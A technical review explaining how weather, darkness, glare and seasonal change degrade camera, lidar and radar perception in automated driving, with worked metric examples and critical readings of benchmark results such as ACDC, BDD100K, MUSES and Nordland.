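# Weather, season and light as sources of error in learned driving and flight perception

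## How weather, season and light change what a camera records

Automated cars, driver-assistance systems and some aircraft use neural networks to find roads, vehicles, pedestrians and runways in camera images. During training, a network receives many images that people have labelled by hand, and a training procedure adjusts its parameters until its output matches the labels. The network then applies the same parameters to new, unlabelled images. Most of the training images show clear days. Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2021) note that clear daytime weather dominates the best-known public sets of driving images. They found that networks trained on such sets do far worse on *ACDC*, their collection of 4,006 Swiss road images in fog, rain, snow and darkness.

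An *adverse condition* is any weather or lighting that makes a scene harder to perceive than it is in clear daylight, such as fog, rain, snow, night or glare. These conditions are common. Zhang, Carballo and colleagues (2021), in *Perception and Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles Under Adverse Weather Conditions*, report that precipitation occurs 11% of the time on average worldwide and that 77% of countries receive snow.

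### What the networks produce and how researchers score it

A segmenter, one of two kinds of network that recur in this field, assigns a class such as road, person or sky to every pixel of a photograph. This task is called *semantic segmentation*. Researchers score a segmenter by *intersection over union* (IoU). For each class, they divide the number of pixels that the network labelled correctly by the number that either the network or the human annotator gave to that class. The average over classes is the *mean intersection over union* (mIoU).

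A 100-pixel image might contain 50 pixels of road, 40 of sky and 10 of car. If a network mislabels four car pixels as road and gets the rest right, sky scores 40/40, or 100%. Road scores 50/54, or 93%, because the four wrong pixels enlarge the denominator, and car scores 6/10, or 60%. The mIoU, the mean of these three scores, is 84%, although 96 of the 100 pixels are right. mIoU gives every class equal weight, however few pixels it fills, so it is sensitive to mistakes on small objects, such as people and bicycles in most road images.

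A detector draws a rectangular box around each object and gives it a class and a confidence score. Researchers judge whether a box is correct by its intersection over union (IoU) with the box a human drew, which is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If the true box is 100 pixels wide and 50 high, and the predicted box is the same size but 20 pixels to the right, the two share 4,000 pixels and together cover 6,000, so the IoU is 0.67. At a threshold of 0.5, the prediction counts as correct.

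*Average precision* then summarizes all the boxes for one class. *DART* (2024) describes the procedure, which starts by sorting the boxes by confidence. Suppose an image set contains four cars, and the detector returns four boxes, of which the first, second and fourth are correct. Going down the list, *precision* (the share of boxes so far that are correct) is 1, 1, 0.67 and 0.75, while *recall* (the share of real cars found so far) is 0.25, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.75. At each of 101 evenly spaced recall values from 0 to 1, the calculation uses the highest precision at that recall or any higher one. Here that gives 1 for the 51 values up to 0.50, 0.75 for the next 25, and 0 for the rest, since the detector never found the fourth car. The average is 69%. This figure is called AP50 because the IoU threshold is 0.50, and its mean over classes is mAP50. Many papers instead report an average over ten thresholds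 from 0.5 to 0.95, which can never exceed AP50, so two figures labelled "mAP" may not be comparable.

Average precision can fail to reflect detections lost to bad weather. *Localization Recall Precision (LRP)* (2018) points out that average precision covers the whole range of recall and gives no guidance on which confidence threshold to use, but a working system has to pick one. If fog lowered every confidence score by the same factor, the order of the boxes would stay the same and so would AP50. But a car that ignores boxes below a fixed score of 0.8 would start to miss vehicles it used to detect.

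### Fog

Fog consists of water droplets, and droplets scatter light. They deflect part of the light from a distant car out of its path to the lens, and they deflect daylight from the sky into that path. The standard model, which Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2017), in *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data*, used to paint artificial fog into clear photographs, has one term for each effect:

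I = J·t + L(1 − t), with t = exp(−βd)

Here I is the brightness the camera records at a pixel, J is the brightness it would have recorded in clear air, and L is the brightness of the fog (the *atmospheric light*). The transmission t is the fraction of the object's light that reaches the camera. It falls exponentially with the distance d in metres, at a rate given by the attenuation coefficient β, which is larger in thicker fog.

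Meteorologists measure fog by visibility, specifically the *meteorological optical range*, the distance over which a beam of light falls to 5% of its original strength. Setting t = 0.05 gives a range of 2.996/β, so β = 0.03 per metre means a visibility of about 100 m. Meteorologists define fog as visibility under 1 km, which corresponds to β above about 0.003 per metre. The 5% threshold is a convention based on human vision. According to the World Meteorological Organization's guidance, *Measurement of Visibility*, Koschmieder proposed a contrast threshold of 2% in 1924, and aviation adopted 5% because pilots must pick out runway markings against the surrounding ground, where the contrast is much lower than that of a dark object against the horizon.

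In fog, a network mostly loses contrast. Subtracting L from both sides of the model's equation gives I − L = (J − L)·t, so the difference between an object and the foggy background shrinks by the factor t. At 50 m and β = 0.03, t = exp(−1.5) = 0.22, so a car keeps 22% of its contrast with the background. If the car's brightness would be 40 in clear air and the fog's is 200, the camera records about 164 for the car, and the difference falls from 160 to 36. At 100 m it falls to 8. Brightness differences within the car, such as between a window and a door, shrink by the same factor.

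The model assumes that fog density and atmospheric light are both uniform, and Sakaridis and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption about light generally holds only by day. At night, the vehicle's own lamps light the droplets in front of it, and the light scattered back casts a bright veil over the image. *Obstacle Detection at Level Crossings under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2026) describes this effect as well as condensation on the lens.

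### Night

A camera pixel collects photons for the length of the exposure. Photons arrive at random, so even under a steady lamp the count varies from one exposure to the next, with a standard deviation equal to the square root of the average count N. The *signal-to-noise ratio* is therefore N/√N = √N. *Noise, signal-to-noise ratio and dynamic range*, a textbook chapter on an MIT server, gives the example of a bright patch that collects 10,000 photons, with a ratio of 100, and a shadow that collects 100, with a ratio of 10. Better electronics cannot reduce this noise, because the randomness is in the light itself. *Physics-based Noise Modeling for Extreme Low-light Photography* (2021) calls it a fundamental limitation that holds even for a perfect sensor.

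Real sensors add a fixed amount of noise when they read out each pixel, and in the dark this becomes the main source of noise. If it amounts to 5 electrons, it lowers the signal-to-noise ratio from 10 to 8.9 for a pixel with 100 photons, and from 3.2 to 1.7 for a pixel with 10.

A longer exposure reduces noise but blurs moving objects. A camera that records 30 frames a second, as the ACDC camera did, can expose each frame for at most a thirtieth of a second. In that time a cyclist crossing at 5 metres per second moves 17 cm. If a metre at the cyclist's distance spans 100 pixels in the image, the bicycle blurs across 17 pixels.

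Night also changes where light comes from. By day the sun and sky light the whole scene. At night headlights light a patch of road and whatever stands in it, street lamps make separate pools of light, windows glow, and the sky turns from one of the brightest parts of the picture into one of the darkest. Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2020), in *Map-Guided Curriculum Domain Adaptation and Uncertainty-Aware Evaluation for Semantic Nighttime Image Segmentation*, list underexposure, noise and motion blur among the hazards of night images. They consider night harder than fog partly because artificial lamps produce such different patterns of light.

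### Glare

Each pixel can hold only so many electrons. Once full, it is *saturated* and records plain white however much more light arrives. At the other end of the scale, readout noise hides faint signals. The ratio between the strongest and faintest signals a sensor can record is its *dynamic range*, which photographers count in stops, each a factor of two. According to the MIT chapter, a phone sensor has about 10 to 12 stops, while an outdoor scene with sun and shadow can span more than 20. Twelve stops is a ratio of about 4,000 to 1, and twenty is about a million to 1. At any exposure, part of such a scene will therefore be pure white or lost in noise.

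Saturation loses information more completely than fog does. A white van and the bright sky behind it may differ in brightness by half, but if both saturate their pixels, the camera records both at the same maximum value, and no later processing can recover the edge between them. In their survey, Zhang and colleagues grade the harm that different conditions do to sensors from 0 to 5, giving ordinary cameras a 5 for strong light, against 4 for fog and for heavy rain. The grades are their judgement, based partly on tests. In one, camera visibility fell almost to zero under a 200,000-lux lamp in a weather chamber. High-dynamic-range cameras, which can for instance merge several exposures, raise the saturation limit considerably, and Zhang and colleagues credit them with most of the improvement at tunnel mouths.

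### Rain and snow

Precipitation degrades camera images in the air, on the lens and on the ground. Falling drops and flakes leave streaks and specks that change from frame to frame, so the next frame often shows what a flake hid in the last one. Precipitation on the lens affects the image for longer. According to Zhang and colleagues, a single drop on the lens can incapacitate a camera of any resolution, and snow that melts on the lens may refreeze into an opaque patch.

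Weather also changes how the ground looks. A wet road acts partly as a mirror, so tail lights and shopfronts appear upside down where a dry road would show grey asphalt. Snow covers lane markings and kerbs. Sakaridis and colleagues trained a separate network for each adverse condition in ACDC and found that road and sidewalk scored lowest in snow, which they attribute to the two surfaces looking alike when covered.

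### Season

Season changes the scene even when the air is clear and the light is good. Bare trees reveal the buildings behind them. Fallen leaves hide kerbs, and verges go from green to brown to white. The sun is also lower in winter. At the latitude of Zurich, the noon sun is about 66° above the horizon in late June and 19° in late December, so a person 1.7 m tall casts a noon shadow of 0.8 m in summer and nearly 5 m in winter, long enough to cross a lane. A low sun is also in the camera's field of view for more of the day, where it can saturate parts of the image.

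Leaves and shadows hide little of the picture. A photograph of a winter street on a dry day can be as sharp and well exposed as one taken in July, and a person would easily recognize what it shows. If a network does worse on the winter photograph, the cause is what the network learned.

### Unfamiliar appearance and missing information

Interpreting most of the later evidence depends on distinguishing unfamiliar appearance from missing information. An image has an *unfamiliar appearance* when its pixels contain everything needed to label it, but the network's training data included no similar images. More or better training can fix this. An image has *missing information* when its pixels no longer determine the answer. If two scenes that need different labels produce the same pixels, any network gives both the same output and is wrong about at least one.

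Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, make nearly the same distinction in statistical terms. *Epistemic* uncertainty is uncertainty about the model, and enough data removes it. *Aleatoric* uncertainty is noise in the observations. *Scalable Uncertainty for Computer Vision with Functional Variational Inference* (2020) notes that aleatoric uncertainty does not rise on inputs unlike the training data. A network that learned to estimate image noise in clear weather may therefore give no warning when it first encounters fog.

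In fog, one kind of loss turns into the other. If pixels were noiseless and t and L were known, solving the scattering equation for J would give the exact clear image. Noise prevents this because dividing by t magnifies the noise along with the picture. For a black car against the horizon in fog with β = 0.03, the table compares the remaining difference in brightness with the photon noise of a single background pixel in good daylight (10,000 photons per pixel) and at dusk (100 photons).

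| Distance | Contrast left | Difference ÷ noise, daylight | Difference ÷ noise, dusk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 m | 47% | 47 | 4.7 |
| 50 m | 22% | 22 | 2.2 |
| 100 m | 5% | 5 | 0.5 |
| 200 m | 0.25% | 0.25 | 0.02 |

In daylight at 50 m the car is pale, but its outline is still much stronger than the noise, and a network trained on foggy images could use it. At dusk at 100 m a single pixel carries almost no information. Averaging over the 400 pixels that a car might fill cuts the noise twentyfold and would still reveal that something is there, but details only a few pixels wide, such as a wing mirror or a person's legs, would be lost. The point at which an object can no longer be detected therefore depends on its size and on the camera, and it shifts if the system can use earlier frames.

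ACDC allows a rough estimate of how much of the real loss comes from unfamiliar conditions and how much from missing information. HRNet, a segmentation network, scores 80.4% mIoU on Cityscapes, a set of clear daytime street scenes, after training on Cityscapes. The same network scores 35.3% on ACDC's adverse images, but 75.0% if it is trained on labelled adverse images instead. These figures suggest that unfamiliarity accounts for about 40 of the 45 points lost. The remaining five don't cleanly measure missing information, because the two datasets differ in camera and location and one may simply be harder. More labels might also shrink the gap, since DeepLabv2, an older network, rose from 47.1% with 100 labelled adverse images to 55.3% with all 1,600. More information may be missing at night, where HRNet reaches only 65.3% after training on all four conditions, compared with at least 74.7%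 in each of the others. This is roughly what the photon arithmetic would lead us to expect.

Human annotators face the same limit. Sakaridis and colleagues mark parts of an image as *invalid regions* when a person cannot identify their content from that image alone. A network may still label these regions correctly, but it is then relying on what streets are usually like, for example that roads tend to continue under snow and pavements tend to run beside them.

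### Domains and operating conditions

Researchers call the conditions in which a model learned from labelled images its *source domain*, and the conditions in which they test or use it its *target domain*. A *domain shift* is a difference between the distribution of the training data and that of the data met in use. Weather shifts the distribution, and so do a new camera, another country's road signs and a different mounting height. Because the term is relative to the training data, night is not a domain shift for a network that learned from night images, even though the camera still receives just as little light.

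The *operational design domain* (ODD), a separate use of the word "domain", is the set of conditions, including weather and time of day, in which a driving system is designed to work. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) takes this definition from SAE J3016, the standard that also defines the levels of driving automation. An ODD can be narrow. The vocabulary entry *operational design domain* gives the example of a system for low-speed traffic on access-controlled freeways, in fair weather and with good lane markings. Only level 5, the highest, has an unlimited ODD. In June 2026 a UN forum approved the first global regulations for automated driving systems (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026), and the draft guidance on GlobalAutoRegs for applying them covers ODDs.

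A manufacturer writes the ODD, but the training images determine the source domain, so the two may not match. If the ODD includes rain but few training images show it, a wet evening is inside the ODD and largely outside the source domain. An ODD limit is also useful only if someone can tell when the vehicle has crossed it. A visibility limit is hard to check because fog with a visibility of 150 m looks much like fog with 250 m. According to Zhang and colleagues, the University of Michigan's driverless Mcity shuttle had a rule that anyone could check, which was to stop running when its windscreen wipers had to stay on continuously.

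## Object detection on recorded drives, with cameras, lidar and radar

Researchers measure the effect of weather on object detectors mostly with recorded drives. They fit sensors to a car, drive through whatever weather occurs, have annotators draw boxes around the objects, and score detectors against those boxes. The fog and darkness are real, but researchers cannot keep the streets and traffic the same as the weather changes, and sometimes the camera differs too. These differences cause much of the disagreement between published figures.

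### Detectors trained on clear days

In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five detectors on 12,424 clear daytime images from BDD100K, a set of 100,000 American road images labelled by weather and time of day. They then tested the detectors, without adapting them, on 3,563 other clear BDD100K images and on ACDC's fog, rain, snow and night images. Three of the detectors belong to the YOLO family, which predicts all boxes in one pass over the image. Faster R-CNN first proposes regions that may contain an object and then classifies them. DETR uses a transformer, a network design that relates every part of the image to every other part. All five detect cars, buses, trucks and people. The table gives each detector's mAP50 on clear days and the percentage of that score it lost in fog, in rain, in snow and at night.

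| Detector | Clear mAP50 | Lost in fog | Lost in rain | Lost in snow | Lost at night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | 60.2% | 0% | 29.4% | 23.5% | 57.5% |
| YOLOv8m | 67.0% | 0.2% | 24.6% | 23.3% | 52.8% |
| YOLO11m | 68.2% | 0% | 24.1% | 24.4% | 53.6% |
| Faster R-CNN | 55.9% | 0% | 19.2% | 16.1% | 50.4% |
| DETR | 28.0% | 3.0% | 35.4% | 24.4% | 62.9% |

The paper's abstract reports the largest loss, 62.9% for DETR at night, but this is probably the least reliable figure in the table. The percentage is large because DETR scored so low on clear days. Its score fell by 17.6 points at night, to 10.4%, while that of YOLO11m, the best detector, fell by 36.5 points. DETR's figures also contradict one another. Average precision cannot be lower than precision multiplied by recall at any point on the list of boxes, because the calculation uses at least that precision for every recall value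 up to that point. For people in fog, Mahin and colleagues give DETR a precision of 0.377 and a recall of 0.525, whose product is 0.198, but an AP50 of 0.166. They must have scored AP50 under different settings from precision and recall, and the DETR column may hold the stricter average over ten thresholds. The other four detectors' losses at night, between 50% and 58%, are a safer summary.

Mahin and colleagues single out buses as the class most sensitive to weather. Depending on the detector, AP50 for buses fell by 45% to 68% in rain and snow and by 77% to 88% at night. They explain the differences between classes by the size and structure of the objects, but buses are larger than cars, which lost little in rain or snow. The number of buses and trucks in the data offers another explanation. These are YOLO11m's results at night:

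| Class | Objects in night images | Clear AP50 | Night AP50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 2,000 | 83.1% | 65.2% |
| Person | 829 | 63.9% | 41.8% |
| Bus | 57 | 62.3% | 13.9% |
| Truck | 22 | 63.4% | 5.7% |

The 79 buses and trucks make up less than 3% of the objects but account for 73% of the loss, because mAP50 weights the four classes equally. The loss over cars and people alone is 27%, half the published figure. Each of the three YOLO models found five of the 22 trucks, and finding three more would have raised recall from 23% to 36%. The training images contain 51 times as many cars as buses, so the detectors had far fewer examples of buses to learn from.

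The rain results have a different problem, which is that the source of some of the images is unclear. The 2021 release of ACDC has 1,000 annotated rain images, and Sakaridis and colleagues withhold the labels of 500 of them for a public benchmark. Mahin and colleagues list 1,661 rain images, although their counts for the other conditions, between 487 and 496, are about what the public labels would supply. If some of the additional rain images show dry streets, the table understates the effect of rain.

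The fog column also leaves out gains, because the formula for the loss sets them to zero. Faster R-CNN scored 60.0% in fog against 55.9% on clear days, and its AP50 for trucks rose from 47.9% to 60.9%. Fog does not make trucks easier to see, so ACDC's fog scenes must be easier than BDD100K's clear ones in some other respect, perhaps because the trucks are closer to the camera or the traffic is thinner. If ACDC's rain and snow scenes are easier in the same way, rain and snow reduce accuracy by more than the table shows.

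The change of dataset could also push the figures in the other direction. BDD100K's images come from American roads and ACDC's from a GoPro camera in Switzerland, so a detector that wasn't trained on images of Swiss streets or from that camera might lose accuracy in any weather. The camera's position also varies within ACDC, since Sakaridis and colleagues mounted it behind the windscreen in fog, rain and snow and in front of the windscreen at night. A test on clear Swiss images would have measured the effect of the new camera and country separately from that of the weather, but Mahin and colleagues did not include one.

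### Confidence scores

A driving system also needs a reliable confidence score for each box. A detector is *calibrated* if its scores match how often its boxes are correct. For example, about 80% of the boxes it scores at 0.8 should be correct. *Expected calibration error* (ECE) measures how far a detector is from this ideal. It is computed by sorting the boxes into bins by confidence and averaging the absolute difference between each bin's average confidence and its share of correct boxes, with each bin weighted by the number of boxes in it.

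Mahin and colleagues measured expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between a detector's confidence and its accuracy. The YOLO detectors had an ECE of about 0.02 on clear days and 0.014 at night. Faster R-CNN's ECE rose from 0.20 on clear days to 0.26 at night and 0.28 in rain, and DETR's rose from 0.44 on clear days to 0.58 at night. Mahin and colleagues conclude that the YOLO detectors' confidence stays reliable in bad weather.

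The YOLO detectors had a slightly lower expected calibration error (ECE) at night, even though they lost more than half of their mAP50. ECE covers only the boxes that a detector draws, so a missed pedestrian has no effect on it. On clear days, 75% of the people YOLO11m reported were really there, and it found 55% of the people present. At night, 74% of the people it reported were really there, but it found only 36% of those present.

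The weighting can also hide calibration errors in the boxes a car would act on, because detectors usually produce many boxes with a confidence near zero. Suppose that 9,000 boxes have an average confidence of 0.01 and 1% of them are correct, while 1,000 boxes have an average confidence of 0.8 and 65% are correct. The ECE is 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.015, about the figure for the YOLO models, even though the high-confidence boxes are correct 15 percentage points less often than their confidence implies.

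### Day and night with the same camera

Comparing conditions within one dataset avoids differences in camera and country. This is easier for night than for fog, because BDD100K contains relatively few fog images (*Object detection in adverse weather conditions for autonomous vehicles using Instruct Pix2Pix*, 2025).

Pavlitska, Stüven and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Specialized Object Detection via Model-Level Mixtures of Experts*, trained several YOLO detectors on about 25,000 BDD100K daytime images, on the same number of night images, and on both sets together. They tested each one on 3,929 day images and 3,929 night images. For YOLOv7 the mAP50 was:

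| Training images | Tested by day | Tested at night |
|---|---|---|
| Day | 60.1% | 49.5% |
| Night | 49.2% | 54.4% |
| Both | 59.7% | 56.5% |

The day-trained YOLOv7 lost 10.6 points at night, or 18% of its daytime score, and five other versions lost between 13% and 25%. These losses are far below the 50% or more that Mahin and colleagues found, and fairly close to the 27% loss for cars and people alone. So the rare classes and the change of dataset probably account for much of the night loss on ACDC. ACDC's nights may also be darker, because Sakaridis and colleagues kept only the parts of each recording where the condition was intense.

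Adding night images recovered 7 of the 10.6 points, helped by a training set twice as large. Pavlitska and colleagues also combined the day-trained and night-trained detectors, using a small network to set each detector's weight for each image. At night the combination scored 54.8%, less than the single detector trained on both day and night images.

Earlier experiments with the same dataset gave different results on how much night training helps. In *BDD100K* (2018), the paper that introduced the dataset, a detector trained on 30,000 daytime images had an average precision of 30.6% by day and 23.6% at other hours. One trained on 30,000 images from those other hours reached 25.3% on them, recovering only 1.7 of the 7 points lost. *WILDS* (2020) reports that on the easier task of listing which kinds of object an image contains, networks trained on BDD100K's usual mix of day and night images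 did slightly better on the non-daytime ones.

nuScenes, a dataset whose recording cars carried six cameras and a lidar, permits a different check. According to *BEVFusion* (2022), a camera-only detector scored 33.7% mAP by day and 13.5% at night, a loss of 60%. A lidar-only detector fell too, from 62.8% to 35.4%, a loss of 44%. Lidar supplies its own light, so darkness cannot explain that. The night recordings must be harder for other reasons, such as an unusual mix of objects. They are also few, with 600 validation samples by the count in *ContextualFusion* (2024). If the harder scenes affected both detectors in the same proportion, darkness itself cost the camera about 29%. This is a rough estimate, but it lies much nearer to the BDD100K results than the raw 60% does.

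### How lidar and radar fail

A lidar sends out short laser pulses and times their echoes to measure the distance to whatever reflected them. Darkness does not affect it, and sunlight has little effect because the receiver admits only a narrow band of wavelengths around the laser's own. In *SAMFusion* (2025), a lidar-only detector found cars within 30 m with an average precision of 95.7% by day and 98.0% at night.

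Fog affects lidar more than it affects a camera. A lidar pulse crosses the fog twice, so the fraction that survives is exp(−2βd) instead of exp(−βd), where β is the fog's extinction coefficient and d is the distance to the object. With β = 0.03 per metre, a camera receives 22% of the contrast of a car 50 m away, but only 5% of a lidar pulse survives the round trip. Droplets near the sensor also reflect part of the pulse into the receiver. This *backscatter* arrives before the echo from the car and can be stronger than it. Snowflakes have a similar effect and can appear in the data as scattered points in the air.

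Visibility is the distance over which 5% of a beam remains. A lidar pulse travels to an object and back, so 5% also remains after the round trip to an object at half the visibility. A fog-chamber measurement in *Seeing Through Fog Without Seeing Fog* (Bijelic, Gruber and colleagues, 2019) agrees with this. Lidars that reach 100 m or more in clear air could measure only to about 25 m once visibility fell below 50 m.

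At 77 GHz, the frequency of the radar that Bijelic and colleagues used, radar waves pass through fog almost undisturbed because they are about 4 mm long, hundreds of times the diameter of a typical fog droplet. But the radar separates directions only to within about 1°, which spans 0.9 m at a distance of 50 m, so if a pedestrian stands beside a parked car, the two may merge into one echo. At 50 m, one pixel of the camera on the same vehicle spans about 2 cm.

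### What combining sensors recovers in fog

Bijelic and colleagues drove 10,000 km through Germany, Sweden, Denmark and Finland with cameras, lidar, radar and a *gated camera*, which fires an infrared flash and opens its shutter only when light returns from a chosen distance. This blocks most of the backscatter from nearer droplets. They trained detectors only on clear-weather recordings and tested them on cars in each kind of weather. Dense fog means visibility below 100 m, and the figures are average precision for cars in the moderate difficulty category.

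| Detector input | Clear | Light fog | Dense fog | Snow or rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 75.8% | 78.5% | 78.3% | 74.4% |
| Lidar | 57.3% | 54.8% | 25.2% | 52.3% |
| Radar | 8.5% | 13.2% | 13.6% | 11.0% |
| All sensors, simple fusion | 78.0% | 78.7% | 68.5% | 75.3% |
| All sensors, adaptive fusion | 85.6% | 88.0% | 81.5% | 83.7% |

Combining the output of several sensors is called *sensor fusion*, and the table shows that it can make detection worse. In dense fog, the simple version, which joins the sensors' data just before the network draws its boxes, scored almost 10 points below the camera alone. The network had learned in clear weather to rely on lidar, which failed in the fog.

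The adaptive version exchanges information between the sensors at several stages and weights it by *entropy*, a measure of how varied the readings are within each small patch of the image. A patch of lidar data with little variation carries little information, so the network can give it less weight. Bijelic and colleagues also switched off sensors at random during training. Trained without any fog data, the adaptive version beat the camera alone by 3 points in dense fog and by 10 in clear weather.

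Later fusion methods still select which sensor to rely on. *SARFusion* (2026) estimates the sensing conditions of the whole scene and then assigns each candidate object to a camera branch, a lidar branch or a branch that uses both.

Surprisingly, the camera row shows better results in dense fog than on clear days. Bijelic and colleagues explain that the foggy scenes have fewer vehicles on the road, so fewer are hidden behind one another. Labels may also contribute, because annotators cannot box a car they cannot see, and a detector is not penalized for missing an unlabeled car.

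The way images are labelled can greatly change a network's score. For *MUSES*, Brödermann, Bruggemann and colleagues (2024) annotated 2,500 Swiss road images in two stages, first from the camera image alone and then with lidar, neighbouring frames, a clear-weather recording of the same place and other aids. The second stage yielded about 1.5 times as many objects. The same camera-only network scored 58.0% against the first set of labels and 46.9% against the second. In fog, 22% of the annotated objects had returned no lidar points, so annotators working from lidar alone would have missed them.

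### Night and snow

MUSES allows a cleaner comparison of conditions because Brödermann and colleagues trained their networks on images from all of them, which reduces the effect of unfamiliar weather. Their task combines segmentation with the separation of individual objects, and they score it by *panoptic quality*. A predicted segment matches a real one if their IoU exceeds 0.5. The score for a class is the sum of the IoUs of the matched pairs, divided by the number of matches plus half the number of false and missed segments. The table gives the average over classes. Its weather columns include both day and night images, and the last row adds radar and an *event camera*, whose pixels report changes in brightness.

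| Sensors | Clear | Fog | Rain | Snow | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 48.8% | 46.5% | 45.4% | 42.2% | 49.4% | 39.4% |
| Camera and radar | 52.9% | 49.5% | 49.9% | 46.1% | 52.9% | 44.8% |
| Camera and lidar | 54.2% | 49.9% | 52.2% | 47.6% | 53.7% | 48.0% |
| All four | 55.3% | 50.3% | 53.8% | 47.9% | 54.1% | 49.7% |

At night the extra sensors raised the score by 10.3 points, about twice as much as by day, narrowing the gap between day and night from 10.0 points to 4.4. Lidar alone accounted for most of the gain, which is consistent with lidar not needing daylight.

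Sensor fusion compensates less well for darkness at longer range. *SAMFusion* combines an ordinary camera, a gated camera (which has its own flash), lidar and radar, and was tested on the recordings by Bijelic and colleagues. For pedestrians within 30 m, average precision was 80.1% by day and 75.5% at night. Between 50 and 80 m it was 40.2% by day and 27.1% at night, about a third lower. At that range, adding radar to a camera and lidar raised the score from 28.6% to 35.0% by day but only from 20.8% to 21.0% at night. Adding the gated camera as well raised the night score to 26.9%.

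The extra sensors also helped in snow, by 5.7 points in MUSES. But they helped by 6.5 points in clear weather, so the gap between clear weather and snow grew slightly, from 6.6 points to 7.4. The gap for fog also widened, from 2.3 to 5.0, while the gap for rain narrowed. The gap for snow probably grew partly because snow degrades the camera and the lidar together, so neither can compensate for the other. A layer of snow also smooths over the kerb, whose shape would otherwise help lidar separate road from pavement.

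*SAMFusion* scored 41.5% for distant pedestrians in snow, against 40.2% over all daytime images. The paper attributes the relative improvement in bad weather to the smaller number of road users in those recordings, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of snow. On the same snowy scenes, *SAMFusion* outperformed the other methods, and the best of those using only camera and lidar reached 25.8%.

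Even the MUSES figures may understate how much snow degrades detection. Brödermann and colleagues coated the glass in front of their cameras and lidar with a water-repellent layer and wiped it regularly during the drives. A car in ordinary use would probably lose more accuracy without some automatic way to keep its sensors clear.

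## Seasonal change seen from the road and from the air

Fog, rain and falling snow pass in a few hours, whereas bare trees, tall crops, lying snow and a low sun last for weeks or months. Snow on a lens melts or is wiped off within minutes, but snow on a verge can lie until March. The confusion of road and pavement that Sakaridis and colleagues found in snow is partly seasonal, because it would persist on the sunny day after the storm.

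Sorting a dataset by weather doesn't reveal how much season degrades perception. In BDD100K, a leafy street in July and a bare one in January can both be labeled clear. Measuring the effect of season requires recordings of the same place at different times of year.

### The same streets over twelve months

*A Cross-Season Correspondence Dataset for Robust Semantic Segmentation* (Larsson, Stenborg and colleagues, 2019) starts from two sets of recordings, each made by driving the same route repeatedly over a year. For CMU Seasons, a car drove 8.5 km through Pittsburgh with one camera facing forward and left and another facing forward and right. For RobotCar Seasons, a car drove 10 km through Oxford, sometimes at night.

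Larsson and colleagues' method relies on the fact that a kerb remains a kerb from one season to the next, so the pixels that show it in April and in January should get the same label. To find such pixels, they built a 3D point cloud for each drive and placed all the clouds in one coordinate system. They paired points that were each other's nearest neighbours, and kept a pair only if the gap between the points was under 1% of their distance from the camera, which is 10 cm at 10 m. They then projected the paired points back into the photographs to get matching pixels. During training, the network labelled the photograph taken in the best conditions, and the training procedure penalized it for labelling the matching pixels differently in the other photograph.

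Larsson and colleagues started with a network trained on Cityscapes, which consists of clear daytime street scenes. They first added a few roughly labelled images from each route (66 for Pittsburgh, 40 for Oxford), then the pixel matches. They repeated the experiment with Mapillary Vistas, which has 18,000 labelled images from many places, seasons and kinds of weather. The scores are mean intersection over union (mIoU).

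| Training data | Pittsburgh | Oxford |
|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 31.2% | 22.2% |
| Cityscapes, rough labels | 73.6% | 45.8% |
| Cityscapes, rough labels, pixel matches | 79.3% | 53.8% |
| Cityscapes, Vistas | 77.4% | 46.8% |
| Cityscapes, Vistas, rough labels | 82.8% | 51.2% |
| Cityscapes, Vistas, rough labels, pixel matches | 85.9% | 59.4% |

Sixty-six rough labels raised the Pittsburgh score by 42 points, but the first row does not isolate the effect of season, because much of that gain probably came from training on images that were taken by sideways-facing cameras and were poorer than those of Cityscapes. The 5.7 points that the pixel matches added in Pittsburgh are a better guide to the effect of season. Larsson and colleagues saw the improvement mostly where the ground lay under yellow leaves or snow. In Oxford the matches added 8 points, but the improvement was most visible on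 night images. When Vistas was already in the training set, the matches added only 3.1 points in Pittsburgh, presumably because Vistas had taught the network some of the same things.

All of these figures are shaky. The test sets hold only 33 images for Pittsburgh and 27 for Oxford, and each set gets a single score across all seasons. Only one of the ten Pittsburgh drives that Larsson and colleagues matched to their reference drive had snow, and it supplied 7% of the image pairs. The matching also works only where the scene keeps its shape. Leaves in a summer treetop have no match in winter, and more than 10 cm of fresh snow raises the ground beyond the matching tolerance within 10 m of the camera. So the method mainly teaches a network about surfaces that change colour but stay in place.

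Larsson and colleagues put the manual work at 32 hours per route, compared with an estimated 28,200 hours for labelling Vistas. *Same Features, Different Day* (Spencer, 2020) required even less, training a network to produce similar features across seasons from labels that indicate only whether two images show the same location.

### Finding the same place again

Most research on repeated routes concerns location rather than labels. *Place recognition* is the task of finding the stored image taken at the same place as the current one. *Localisation* is the further task of estimating the vehicle's position on a map.

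The standard seasonal test for place recognition uses footage of the 729 km Nordland Railway, which the Norwegian broadcaster NRK filmed in 2012 from the front of a train in winter, spring, summer and autumn. The rails fix the camera's path, and *What you see is what you get* (2023) points out that the recordings therefore have no change of viewpoint and isolate the change of season. They isolate it only partly, because there is one journey per season, and the data cannot separate the season from the light and weather on that journey.

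Scores on Nordland are also hard to compare. *Single-View Place Recognition under Seasonal Changes* (2018) attributes this to research groups dividing the film differently into training and test parts. In at least one case the parts overlapped. According to *Lightweight Unsupervised Deep Loop Closure* (2018), an earlier model had trained on all but the last hour of each film, including the stretch used to test it. Scores also depend on what counts as a correct match. The partition in *Single-View Place Recognition under Seasonal Changes* treats five consecutive frames, taken one second apart, as the same place. With 28,865 frames over 729 km, that is about 100 m of track. Recent work still uses the railway on a small scale, as in *Improving Visual Place Recognition with Sequence-Matching Receptiveness Prediction* (2025), which matches winter images to summer ones with 1,000 test images.

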